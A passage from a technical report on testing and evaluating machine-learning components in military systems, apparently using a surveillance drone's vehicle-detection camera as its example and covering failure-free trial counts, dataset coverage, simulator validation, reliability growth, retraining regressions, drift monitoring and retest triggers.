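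Unlisted features also make the worst cases hard to predict. Ordinary regression assumes that errors follow a bell curve around the fitted line, so very large errors are rare. The Department of Defense's developmental guidebook warns that errors from learned models often lack these smooth tails and extreme outliers are not unusual, especially far from the centre of the data.

Searching for failures can uncover such outliers, but it favours hard images, so estimating the failure rate in use requires a representative sample instead.

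### How many clean trials

The example safety criterion allowed the team to report at most 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as military, with 95 per cent confidence. Suppose testers will accept the system only if it makes no such error during the test. How many civilian vehicles must they include in the test?

If each vehicle carries a probability *p* of an error, the chance of no error is 1 − *p* for one vehicle and (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* independent vehicles. Testers want a system right at the limit to get through by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time. Call that tolerated chance *α*, set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to it, take logarithms and solve:

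*n* = ln(*α*) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *α* at 0.05 and *p* at 0.01, *n* is just over 298, so testers need 299 vehicles without an error. For a limit of 0.1 per cent they need 2,995. When *p* is small, *n* is close to 3/*p*. A limit of one in a million would require about three million trials without an error, so engineers need other methods for very rare catastrophic failures.

A pass means that a system with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would have had at most one chance in twenty of passing. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of being good. The rule also often fails systems that are within the limit. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, gets through 299 trials without an error only 22 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1 per cent does so 74 per cent of the time. If testers raise the number of trials to 473, they can allow one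 error, and the system with the 0.1 per cent rate then passes 92 per cent of the time. They have to choose between the two plans beforehand, because a tester who sees one error in 299 trials and then decides to carry on to 473 gives a bad system a second chance to pass.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the system works, so the rule applies unchanged to a learned component. But the rule assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the operational profile, and image data often violate that assumption.

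A drone that circles a bus for ten seconds, taking three pictures a second, collects 30 nearly identical images. Ten buses give 300 pictures, but if the model gives the same answer for all 30 pictures of a bus, the test contains only ten independent trials. Ten trials without an error rule out only error rates above 26 per cent, whereas 300 independent trials without an error would be enough for the 1 per cent limit. Testers should count buses rather than pictures, or flights if all the buses on one flight share the same haze.

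Near-duplicates cause a different problem when they appear in both the training and test data. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes a detector for surveillance drones whose developers more than tripled their image set by moving objects, rotating and mirroring images, and changing backgrounds and brightness. They then split the enlarged set into training, validation and test data. If such a split puts an image in the training data and its mirror image in the test data, the test score partly reflects memorization. Developers can avoid this by splitting the original images before making altered copies.

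The rule treats the system as a black box. Freeman and Wach (2023), in *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, propose that testers could reach the same assurance with fewer samples if they had access to the model, and fewer still if they also had its training data. If so, the reduction would help a programme decide how much to pay for the rights to the model and data. The idea is plausible, since testers who know that the training data include no snow would know to test the system in snow. But Freeman and Wach offer it as a hypothesis, with a framework and pilot scenarios for studying it, and report no measured reduction in samples.

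### Counting combinations

A test sample that matches how often conditions occur in the field can leave out uncommon ones. If one field image in a thousand shows a vehicle in snow at dusk, a sample of 299 images will probably include none. Combinatorial testing addresses this by checking which combinations of conditions a test set includes.

Ten factors at three levels each give 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, far too many to fly. But there are only 45 ways to choose two factors, and each choice has nine pairs of values, which makes 405 pairs. Every test includes 45 of these pairs, one for each choice of two factors, and 15 well-chosen tests can include all 405.

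A dataset's coverage is the share of possible combinations of feature values that appear in it at least once. Lanus and Freeman give an example with an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl, each described by whether it has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. These three features form three pairs, each with four possible combinations, for a total of 12. The four animals show ten of them, so two-way coverage is 83 per cent. The two missing combinations are an animal that has hair but doesn't bear live young, and an ocean animal that lays eggs.

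Testing every pair of factor values is enough for much conventional software, because nearly all failures involve only a few interacting factors and a faulty combination usually fails the first time it occurs. But Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that learned models learn from repetition, so a combination that occurs once in the training data may not affect what the model learns. Testing a combination once is also weak evidence that the model handles it. A model that finds half of all trucks beside hedges at dusk has an even chance of passing a test with one such truck.

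A test set can meet coverage and sample-size requirements together. For any two of the ten factors, each image shows one of nine pairs of values, so a perfectly balanced set needs 9 × 299 = 2,691 independent images to include every pair 299 times. That number is practical for stored images but hardly for live flights. Someone must also decide which combinations can occur, since some, such as thick snow in tropical forest, are rare.

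### Comparing the test set with the training set

Coverage can also measure how far one dataset differs from another. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure for this, set-difference coverage. If *T* is the set of combinations in the test data and *S* the set in the training data:

set difference = number of combinations in *T* but not in *S* / number of combinations in *T*

A set difference of zero means that every test combination appeared in the training data, and one means that none did. In an experiment with images of aircraft in California, a model trained on images from the south of the state did worse on images from the north, but a model trained on northern images did not do worse on southern ones. The northern images included 98 per cent of the pairs found in the southern ones, a set difference of 2 per cent. The southern images included only 88 per cent of the northern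 pairs, a set difference of 12 per cent. The larger set difference coincided with the loss of performance. Two regions make a small sample, and the result shows only the direction of the change in performance.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test on handwritten digits in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, an earlier paper with the same title as the slides. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated digits, 10,000 at each angle. They described every image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape closes on itself, how much ink it has, and its region on a map that a second network produced by grouping similar images. An image counted as covered if every pair of its factor values occurred in the training data.

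| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from test | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

The coverage measure identifies hard images well but predicts overall accuracy poorly. At every angle, the network did much worse on images with a pair absent from training. But the share of test pairs absent from training hardly changed while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 per cent. The share of training pairs absent from the test set did rise as accuracy fell, but pairs the test images lack are an odd explanation for why those images are difficult. At 45 degrees, about three-quarters of the errors were on images whose pairs had all appeared in training. When Cody and colleagues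 left out the map region, the only factor that reflected rotation, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared.

An uncovered combination of factors is a useful warning that developers can act on. Lanus and Freeman report that retraining a model with a few images from the missing combinations improved accuracy more than retraining it with the same number of random images. Full coverage offers little reassurance, however, because the list of factors may omit an important one.

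Newer studies examine how often combinations occur. The 2025 pilot study by Lanus and colleagues found that an uneven mix in the training data could raise or lower performance, and that more data might not remove the effect. In *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (2026), Badorf, Durso and colleagues looked for combinations that were much more common in one class than in another, and used them to cut the number of features a model needs. This worked about as well as an established statistical method, and the results were easier for people to read. Neither study gives a frequency at which a tester could say that a combination has enough examples.

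### Why running every line proves little

Conventional software testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the program that their tests have exercised. Line coverage counts lines of code, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. Life-critical aviation software must meet a stricter standard, which requires testers to show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024), a poster from Virginia Tech and NIST, the US standards institute, points out that this standard doesn't fit neural networks.

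The camera's model multiplies pixel values by parameters, adds up the results, sets negative totals to zero, and repeats this for each layer. One picture of an empty field runs practically every line of this code, so a tester can reach full line coverage without learning anything about how the model handles trucks. The decisions that ordinary software makes in its code are instead encoded in the model's parameters, which the coverage tool treats as data. Structural coverage still makes sense for the ordinary code around the model, such as the routine that resizes images or sends flags to the operator.

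Researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) mentions DeepXplore, a tool that measures coverage of neurons, the network's individual computing units, instead of lines of code. A neuron counts as covered once a test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold. If the tests cover 900 of 1,000 neurons, neuron coverage is 90 per cent.

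The weakness of neuron coverage is that the same neurons may respond whether the final answer is right or wrong. Cody and colleagues report that Li and colleagues found no correlation between neuron coverage and errors on natural images. Li and colleagues also argued that most of the combinations it counts never arise naturally, and that many correspond to inputs an attacker has altered. Cody and colleagues present their digit results as a refutation, but they measured coverage over features of the data. Their results support that kind of coverage but do not refute the criticism of neuron coverage.

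Another proposal, surprise adequacy, measures how far a network's internal response to a test image lies from its responses to training images. A good test set should then span a range from familiar to surprising. In the digit experiment, Cody and colleagues also sorted images by region of the second network's map, treating a whole region as unfamiliar if any image in it had an unfamiliar pair. At 45 degrees, the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar images shrank from 31 points to 16, and at 75 and 90 degrees the network did slightly better on the supposedly unfamiliar images. This is only indirect evidence about surprise adequacy, because the map came from a separate network, but the husky in snow suggests the same limit. A network that has learned to detect snow may respond to that picture much as it does to a wolf, so the image would measure as familiar even though the network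 misclassifies it.

Both measures may still help testers choose which of a hundred thousand unlabelled pictures to label first, but neither should be part of an acceptance criterion.

### Four datasets and two measures of adequacy

The Department of Defense's operational test manual names four datasets and specifies who may see them.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Developers, with access for testers |
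| Validation | Checking progress and tuning settings | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's capabilities and limits | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Evaluating operational performance | Testers only |

The last row has no close equivalent for conventional equipment. A model's developers can unintentionally tune it to a test set they know, whereas a radio won't perform better just because its makers know which hill the testers will use. The programme manager and the test organisations jointly appoint a trusted agent to help maintain the test data. The withheld set must be representative of operations, include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and become more comprehensive over time.

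The manual requires that the independent set have "no common instance" with the other three. Read literally, this rules out sharing the same image between sets but allows consecutive frames of one video to be split between them. Testers should set a stricter rule that keeps all data from a flight, and preferably from a site, in one dataset. They should also limit what they tell developers after a test. If a developer receives a detailed score on the withheld set after each of 20 versions and keeps the best version, the developer has used that set for tuning.

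The manual suggests two measures of a test's adequacy. One is the diversity of the test set, meaning how similar it is to the training data. The other is whether the dataset contains the combinations of features found in the operational environment. These measures closely resemble set-difference and combinatorial coverage, and DOT&E, which issued the manual, also funded Lanus and Freeman's 2025 paper. The manual gives no pass value for either measure, and the digit results suggest that a universal one would mean little.

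A dataset can hardly match the field's proportions and also include plenty of every rare combination. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) faces this problem when applying the European aviation regulator's coverage objectives to simulated near-collisions in the air. Its method checks representativeness before completeness, because any data added to correct the proportions would invalidate an earlier check of the combinations. But adding data to fill in rare combinations, such as images of snow at dusk, distorts the proportions again. Testers could more simply use two datasets, one drawn in field proportions to measure failure rates and another built to cover combinations and find weak spots. The manual's familiar and unfamiliar examples should be separated in the same way, because an average over both doesn't describe any real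 mission.

### Pictures and flights from a simulator

Simulation can supply scenes that are too rare, expensive or dangerous to capture in flight. The manual allows synthetic images even in the independent set, if the test plan identifies them. Before testers rely on a simulation, officials accredit it for a stated use. Accreditation rests on verification, which checks that the simulator works as its designers intended, and validation, which checks that its results match reality closely enough. Engineers might validate a radio simulator by comparing its predicted signal strengths with measurements at a dozen sites. The physics of radio waves then gives them good reason to trust its predictions at a thirteenth site.

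These checks remain necessary for a learned component, but a simulator that passes them can still give misleading results. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that models may be sensitive to features that people and traditional algorithms ignore. For example, simulated trucks might have slightly sharper edges than simulated barns. A pilot in a training simulator would not notice the difference, but a camera model could use it to find every truck. Small errors in the timing of sensor inputs can have a similar effect. When the guidebook appeared in February 2025, the department had published no procedures for validating and accrediting machine-learning models.

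Testers therefore need to compare the model's answers on real and simulated pictures scene by scene, as they would compare a compressed model's answers with the original's. Suppose they photograph 200 vehicles and simulate a copy of every scene, and the model misses 20 vehicles in each set. If only two of the missed vehicles are the same in both sets, the overlap is no better than chance. The failure rates match, but the model is failing for different reasons in the simulator, so searching for failures there would send developers after faults that don't occur with real pictures.

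Testers can also look for artefacts directly by training a simple classifier to separate real pictures from simulated ones. If it succeeds easily, the pictures contain some cue that a target detector might also use. Testers can then alter suspected cues, for example by redrawing the same scene with different software or softening the edges, and see whether the detector's output changes when a person's judgement would not.

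Realistic pictures are not enough to validate synthetic data. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) reports an experiment that deleted the rarest object classes from the training labels of 30,000 synthetic images and left the pictures alone. Standard measures of visual realism did not change. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall across classes, fell from 0.325 with 80 classes labeled to 0.031 with ten. Much of that fall comes from the averaging, because a detector scores about zero on classes it never learned. The result still shows that validation has to include the labels and the mix of objects.

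Some methods extend validation from a few live tests to many simulated ones, but the guidebook warns that they cannot cover regions with no live data where behaviour may be highly nonlinear. It suggests combining live tests with a series of increasingly faithful simulations, each used to check the assumptions of the simpler ones. The most faithful simulations should run the system's actual software, because a substitute may miss important failures.

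Freeman and Wach propose Bayesian methods for combining evidence from such stages. Their pilot scenarios used a cheap drone and a better one, with footballers on video standing in for friends and enemies. In the simplest version, testers count each simulated flight as some fraction of a live one. If the fraction is a tenth, 1,000 clean simulated flights and 199 clean live ones count as 299 clean live flights, enough for the 1 per cent limit. The fraction has to come from the picture-by-picture comparison. If that shows the model relied on an artefact, the right fraction may be zero, and the 199 live flights then rule out only failure rates above about 1.5 per cent.

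## Suitability: reliability, maintenance and retesting

A drone that flew well in its trial must also keep working through a year of operations, and the unit using it needs a way to repair it when it fails. These requirements come under operational suitability. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) requires test strategies to cover the reliability, availability and maintainability of hardware and software, how the programme reports and corrects failures, and how it plans to improve reliability over time. The established methods transfer to the drone's hardware, but several rest on assumptions that don't hold for its machine-learning model.

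### Failure-free hours

Testers usually express reliability as the mean time between failures. The simplest model, the exponential, assumes that a working unit is equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has already run. If the mean is *θ* hours, the chance that a unit runs for *t* hours without failing is:

*R*(*t*) = *e*^(−*t*/*θ*)

An onboard computer that averages 100 hours between failures has a 92 per cent chance of running through an eight-hour day without a failure, but only a 37 per cent chance of running for 100 hours without one.

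To demonstrate a mean of 100 hours, testers can use the earlier rule for clean trials, with hours in place of vehicles. A computer right at the limit has a chance *e*^(−*T*/*θ*) of running for *T* hours without a failure. Setting this equal to *α*, the tolerated chance of a lucky pass, gives the test length:

*T* = −*θ* × ln(*α*)

At 80 per cent confidence, *α* is 0.2 and *T* is 161 hours. If testers want to allow one failure, they need about 299 hours.

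The hours can come from several units. In workshop slides on electronic parts, NASA (2023) uses the same formula and counts 231 parts running for 1,000 hours each as 231,000 device-hours. Seven drone computers running for 23 hours each would supply the 161 hours. Adding hours across units this way depends on the assumption of a constant failure rate. Under the formula, 161 computers running for one hour each would also pass, but that test would find only the parts that fail soon after they are switched on.

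An average from a short test can mislead. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, from SaRS, a British society of reliability engineers, gives the example of a system with five failures in 500 hours. The average is 100 hours between failures, but the test gives only 38 per cent confidence that the true mean is at least 100 hours, and 93 per cent confidence that it is at least 50 hours.

All of this carries over to the computer, camera and battery that the model depends on. Heat, vibration and dust damage a circuit board in the same way whatever program it runs. Testers should run the real model during the test, because continuous image processing can make a processor much hotter than idling does. As was true long before machine learning, bearings and other parts that wear out need a reliability model in which the failure rate rises with age.

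### Errors that depend on the input

A model's parameters don't wear out, so the camera's model will return the same wrong answer for the same pixels in its thousandth hour as in its first. Only the images it receives will change. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) similarly contrast mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable, repeatable ways, with AI systems, whose failures can depend on context and are hard to anticipate.

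Suppose the model makes an error on 0.1 per cent of clear scenes and 20 per cent of scenes with snow.

| Scenes with snow | Overall error rate | Average scenes per error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 1.1% | 91 |
| 50% | 10% | 10 |

The error rate rises ninefold between the second row and the third, although nobody has changed the system. Testers could report 91 scenes per error in October and a crew flying in January could report ten, and both figures would be accurate.

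If *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the shares of scenes in each condition, and *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the model's error rates in them, then:

overall error rate = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

The error rates for each type of scene apply to one version of the model. The shares of each type make up the operational profile, which depends on where and when a commander sends the drone. The claim that "the model makes at most two errors per 100 scenes" is therefore incomplete, because the same model can stay within that limit in one place and exceed it in another. A testable claim would be that this version of the model makes at most two errors per 100 scenes when no more than 5 per cent of the scenes contain snow.

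Testers can also use the formula in reverse to tell the commander how much snow the criterion allows. With these error rates, the model meets the 2 per cent criterion until about 9.5 per cent of scenes are snowy. That figure is more useful for planning than a single mean, and it remains valid if the unit moves, as long as snow in the new place looks like snow in the test.

Hand-written software doesn't wear out either, and engineers who measure its reliability have long had to state how people will use it. But they can often trace a failure to a particular function and ask how often users call it. With the camera, testers may not know which conditions to include in the formula.

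Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure and documented evidence as well as an operating envelope. The definition matters for the camera because missing a truck in one image may do no harm if the model flags the truck a second later. The example suitability criterion therefore counted only faults that caused the mission to fail.

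### Why the average misleads

The exponential model also assumes that failures occur independently, but errors cluster in flights over snow. Suppose a flight covers 20 scenes, and one flight in 20 is entirely over snow. The overall error rate is still 1.1 per cent. If errors fell at random, 80 per cent of flights would have none. With the clustering, 98 per cent of clear flights and 1 per cent of snow flights have none, or 93 per cent overall. The 80 per cent estimate is therefore too low for clear flights and far too high for snow flights.

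A test can easily miss those flights. To show with 80 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of flights have no fault that makes the mission fail, testers need 32 flights without such a fault. If they draw the 32 at random from this profile, there is about one chance in five that none will be over snow. They can avoid this by testing each condition separately.

Repeated passes over the same vehicles help to show whether errors depend on the input. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often several repeated attempts all succeed. If a model finds 90 per cent of vehicles on average and its misses are random from pass to pass, it will find only 59 per cent of them on all five passes. If it always misses the same vehicles, the figure will be 90 per cent. In the second case, extra passes won't help the operator, and the developers should look at what the missed vehicles have in common.

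Accelerated testing needs similar care. To learn quickly how long a circuit board will last, engineers heat it and use a known relation between temperature and ageing to convert the result to normal conditions. Pan and colleagues describe three counterparts for AI. Testers can run more tasks in the time available, make the inputs harder, or make the surroundings harsher. Results from extra snow scenes are easy to convert to normal conditions because the profile records how common snow is, but no known law relates the error rate on deliberately corrupted images to the error rate in use.

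### Records from automated cars

The longest public record of repeated failures in a learned system comes from cars. California requires companies testing automated vehicles to report each disengagement, or exit from self-driving mode. Disengagements happen when the AI system or the human driver decides it isn't safe to continue, according to *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025). In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2021) treated disengagements as recurrent events, failures that can happen many times to the same vehicle, and modelled how their rate changed. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses records of this kind to plan later tests.

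Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements by four companies' cars from December 2017 to November 2019. They fitted a simple model to each company's monthly totals:

expected disengagements in month *t* = miles driven × *e*^(*a* + *bt*)

A negative *b* means the rate per mile is falling. For Waymo, *b* was −0.021, a fall of about 2 per cent a month. Its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate, was 0.011 if disengagements arrive independently. But Waymo's monthly totals varied about twice as much as independent events would. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 0.016, which made the apparent improvement indistinguishable from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still showed a falling rate after the same correction, while Zoox showed no trend.

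The cars have changed since 2019, so the method matters more here than the ranking. When disengagements cluster, the same number of miles gives a less precise estimate of their rate. If the variance of the counts is three times what independent events would produce, as Pony AI's nearly was, testers need about three times the mileage for the same precision. Disengagements per mile also fall when a company moves its cars from city streets to quiet suburbs, and rise when it tells its drivers to be more cautious, even if the cars themselves haven't changed. A military programme should therefore log the conditions and model version for every flight, as well as the hours.

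*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) addresses the case where an error in one component causes errors in others. The drone has this problem if its detector mistakes a haystack for a vehicle and passes it to the model that sorts trucks from buses.

### Retraining as a repair

New equipment usually becomes more reliable during testing, because engineers fix the faults that testers find. Reliability-growth models describe this trend and project it forwards. A common one gives the expected number of failures by hour *t* as *λt*^*β*, where a *β* below 1 means reliability is improving. If *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, testers expect ten failures in the first 100 hours and only ten more in the next 300. The current mean time between failures rises from 20 hours at hour 100 to 40 hours at hour 400.

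The projection assumes fixes accumulate. An engineer who strengthens a cracked bracket doesn't expect the radio's battery to start failing. But when developers retrain the camera's model on more images of snow, the learning algorithm may adjust every parameter, including those the model uses to find vehicles beside hedges.

The invented figures below show how an update might change results on 1,000 stored test images. "Repaired" images are those the old version got wrong and the new version gets right, and "broken" images are the reverse.

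| | Snow | Hedgerow | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 200 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Errors, old version | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Repaired | 50 | 2 | 8 | 60 |
| Broken | 5 | 22 | 3 | 30 |
| Errors, new version | 15 | 30 | 25 | 70 |

Errors beside hedges have tripled, even though the fall in total errors from 100 to 70 looks like reliability growth. In a summer with no snow, with scenes split evenly between hedges and "other", the error rate would rise from 5 to 9.6 per cent.

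The most useful metric for such regressions is the share of images that the old version got right and the update gets wrong, here 3 per cent. Testers should report it for each condition, along with the share that the update corrects, here 6 per cent overall. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they need only the images that one version got right and the other got wrong. Beside hedges, the update got 22 images wrong that the old version had got right, and corrected two. If the versions were equally good there, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 20,000 tests.

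The same training data can also produce different models. In its AI manual, the Department of Defense tells operational testers to allow for this. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the images in random order, so two runs can produce models with the same overall score that fail on different images. Developers can measure the effect by training, say, five models on identical data. If the error rate beside hedges ranges from 4 to 12 per cent across the five, a three-point change after the next update may be due to this randomness rather than the new images.

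For these reasons, testers shouldn't use a growth curve to credit the next version with reliability that nobody has measured. They can still plot each version's error rate on a fixed profile, provided they allow for the rate to rise between versions. They should also test and store the exact parameter file that the unit will receive, because repeating the training may not reproduce it.

### Maintaining a model

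A technician repairs a radio by replacing a circuit board, and testers can time the job. Repairing a model takes more steps. According to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report to the Department of the Air Force (DAF), the aircraft must record its sensor data in a form suitable for training, and trained staff must label the data. Developers must then retrain the model, test it under old and new conditions, and send it back to the aircraft.

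For a machine-learning component, the equivalent of repair time is the interval from the first bad result to having a tested replacement on the aircraft. Testers should time each step, because the slowest may not be training. Labelling 5,000 images at 30 seconds each, for example, would take one person about 42 hours. Availability, conventionally the share of time that equipment is fit for use, also needs a new definition, because a camera that misses most vehicles in snow, unlike a dead radio, still appears to be working.

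The choice of images to save affects the repair. According to the National Academies, some automated-car systems selectively record moments when the AI and the driver disagree. The drone could likewise save each image on which the operator rejects a flag. That would collect many false alarms but none of the vehicles that both the model and the operator missed, so the drone should also save some images at random.

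Rollback, a return to the previous version, is much faster than retraining. Under the operational test manual, testers should support the ability to return to earlier versions or safer modes if performance becomes a problem. Rollback will fix errors that an update introduced on the hedgerow images, but not errors caused by a change of season, because the old version receives the same snowy images. Testers should practise rollback on the aircraft, since an old model may not run with newer camera software.

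Programmes therefore still need a test team after fielding. The Department of Defense warns in its developmental guidebook that they will have to keep and fund staff, tools and facilities that they might otherwise have cut once a system was in service.

### Watching for drift

Drift is a change in the inputs, or in what they mean, that happens after testing and alters the model's performance. The guidebook lists new missions, enemy reactions and general changes in the world among the causes of drift. Programmes typically detect it by comparing recent inputs with the data used to train and test the model. For the camera, software on the ground might sort images by brightness. If 5 per cent of the test images were very bright but 40 per cent of last week's were, someone should check whether snow is the cause. The guidebook adds that this monitoring may require recording equipment that no single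 mission needs.

Setting the alarm involves a trade-off between false alarms and late ones. Pan and colleagues advise choosing the method according to how much harm each would do, and warn that dependence between successive inputs makes simple statistical tests unreliable. Hundreds of bright images of one white roof, for example, are not independent, just as the repeated pictures of one bus were not.

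Even a well-set alarm can miss a loss of accuracy, because it only compares images with other images and doesn't check whether the model's answers are right. Suppose another model on the drone separates military trucks from civilian ones, and the enemy starts moving troops in ordinary farm trucks. The images look the same and are just as common as before, so the alarm has no change to detect, even though many of the correct answers are now different.

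Monitors can also miss changes in features that nobody measures. The frost that removed the tyre tracks in the earlier example would not have changed the brightness of the scene, so a monitor that tracked only brightness would have missed it. Changes in targets are hard to detect because targets are rare. If only one image in 50 contains a vehicle, every vehicle could look different while 98 per cent of the images stayed the same. Monitors also give false alarms, for example when crops turn from green to brown without affecting the model's performance.

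Confidence scores can stay high when accuracy falls, as they did in the Air Force's target-recognition program. Testers can measure the loss directly only by checking the program's output against correct labels for recent images. They need a sample of about 70 vehicles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in recall from 90 to 80 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. At one vehicle per 50 images, they would have to check 3,500 random images, which takes nearly ten hours at ten seconds each. Checking only the images the program flagged would be quicker, but testers would not find the vehicles it missed.

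A unit can get some labels with little extra work by flying over its own vehicles, whose positions it knows. A sudden fall in the share of these vehicles that the model finds is a strong warning, but a steady share is weaker evidence that the model still works, because the unit's trucks may not look like the enemy's.

### Units without a good connection

Commercial systems for maintaining models often assume a fast, permanent link to a data centre. The National Academies committee points out that many forward units won't have one, especially in a crisis. Such a unit can receive a repaired model much more easily than it can send back the data needed to repair it. At one megabit per second, sending 5,000 images of 4 megabytes each (20 gigabytes in total) would take 44 hours, while receiving the compressed model, at 100 megabytes, would take only about 13 minutes.

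The committee expects that some units will need computers and trained people to retrain and retest models in the field, and will later send their updates to a central system. Retraining in the field fixes a model sooner but creates more versions of it. If ten units each retrain the model, the result is ten different models, each with a small amount of local evidence. Merging the ten updates centrally then creates an eleventh version that nobody has tested.

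A more cautious arrangement would give each aircraft two tested versions of the model and a small set of stored test images. The unit would check the model against those images after any change and send back only the most puzzling new images and a random sample of the rest. The model would adapt more slowly, but every version in use would have been fully tested.

### What should trigger a retest

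A model that was ready when a unit received it can become "un-ready", in Browne and Bailey's word, after retraining or drift. The operational test manual requires each programme manager to write down the criteria that will trigger new operational or live-fire tests after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in design or environment that may require more testing. It must also name the metrics that testers must re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models, and what regression testing follows.

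The manual gives no fixed list of triggers and no thresholds, so two programmes with the same camera could set quite different rules. A reasonable set for the drone might look like this:

| Change | Retest | Old evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| Different onboard computer | Hardware reliability, and a comparison of outputs on stored images | Model scores, if the outputs match |
| New score for raising a flag | Recalculation from stored scores, and a check of operator workload | Hardware hours and the stored scores |
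| Retrained model | Regression suite, independent test dataset and comparison flights | Hardware hours, but no model scores without a check |
| New region or season | Any condition that earlier tests left out | Error rates in familiar conditions, with new weights |
| Drift alarm | A labelled random sample | All of it, unless the sample shows a loss |

Some systems can change without an obvious update. For example, an agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks may behave differently because of those notes.

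The regression suite is the set of stored tests that testers must run on every new version. For the camera, it should include examples of every condition in the operational profile, past failures, and a regular supply of recent images, so that developers don't tune the model to a fixed set. As with a compressed model, testers have to accept some disagreements. They could limit broken images for each condition and allow none on a short list of critical scenes. With 40 conditions and a 5 per cent chance of a false warning in each, a harmless update will trigger about two warnings on average, so testers should check the flagged conditions on fresh images before rejecting an update.

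### How much old evidence to keep

Official and academic advice on retesting differs in emphasis. The developmental guidebook concludes that fixed test configurations are "a thing of the past" for systems that developers keep retraining, and that an evaluation must therefore apply beyond the version tested. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence expires when the model or its data change, and that testers must repeat the affected parts of the evaluation. Those parts are hard to identify when a model has been retrained. Another chapter of the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) relays speakers' warnings that performance could change significantly with every update.

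Testers can limit the damage by measuring how often the old and new versions disagree. If the new version makes an error, either the old version gave the same wrong answer or the two versions disagreed. It follows that, on the same operational profile:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + disagreement rate

Testers can measure disagreement without labels, so they can use thousands of ordinary images from recent flights. Suppose earlier trials showed an error rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and the old and new versions agree on all of 2,995 independent images. The disagreement rate is then below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and the new version's error rate is below 1.1 per cent with at least 90 per cent confidence. A change of processor or a small software fix could well pass this check.

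A retrained model usually disagrees with the old version too often for the bound to be useful. In the earlier table, the two versions disagreed on 90 of the 1,000 images. But because the camera gives a yes-or-no answer, exactly one version is right whenever they disagree, so testers can label just those 90 images and calculate the change in error rate precisely. They can then add that change to the old error rate, provided the old rate came from the same profile.

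The Department of Defense's (2025) guidebook on autonomous systems also lists continuous testing and "task-based certifications" among its methods. Certifying a system task by task could save a programme from repeating every test after each change. With a learned component, testers would first have to check that an update meant for one task has not changed performance on the others.

### Choosing between the options

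| Option | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model fixed | Regular labelled checks | Performance falls as conditions change |
| Retrain centrally and repeat the full trial | Weeks of flying for each update | The repair arrives after the snow has melted |
| Retrain centrally, then use the regression suite and a few flights | Days of work for each update | The update breaks something outside the suite |
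| Retrain in the unit | Staff, computers and labels in the field | Many versions with little evidence for each |
| Carry two versions with a rule for choosing between them | Testing the rule as well as both models | A crew flies with the wrong version |

For a camera whose detections are checked by an operator, central retraining with a regression suite and comparison flights seems the best default. If these tests miss a regression, the camera will fail to flag some vehicles, but the crew will still have its ordinary video, and a full six-week trial would take up most of the winter. Pressure to deploy new models quickly will also push programmes towards the shorter tests. The full trial is easier to justify for a component that can fire a weapon or steer the aircraft, and keeping an older model with known weaknesses may be safer than installing a better one with unknown weaknesses.

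The two-version option deserves attention despite its complexity. In the earlier table, the old version made 100 errors and the new one made 70. Using the new version over snow and the old one everywhere else would result in 55, and the existing evidence about hedgerows would still apply. The crew could choose the version before take-off by looking at the ground. Testers would need fresh images to confirm the gain, because they chose this rule after seeing these results.

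## Suitability: the operators and their reliance on the system

A unit can have a reliable aircraft and a well-maintained model and still use them badly. Testers have long measured workload, training and the human interface. Like realistic missions, these measures carry over to a learned component because they don't depend on how it works. But they don't show whether operators know when to rely on the model, so testers need further measures for that.

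### Measures that carry over

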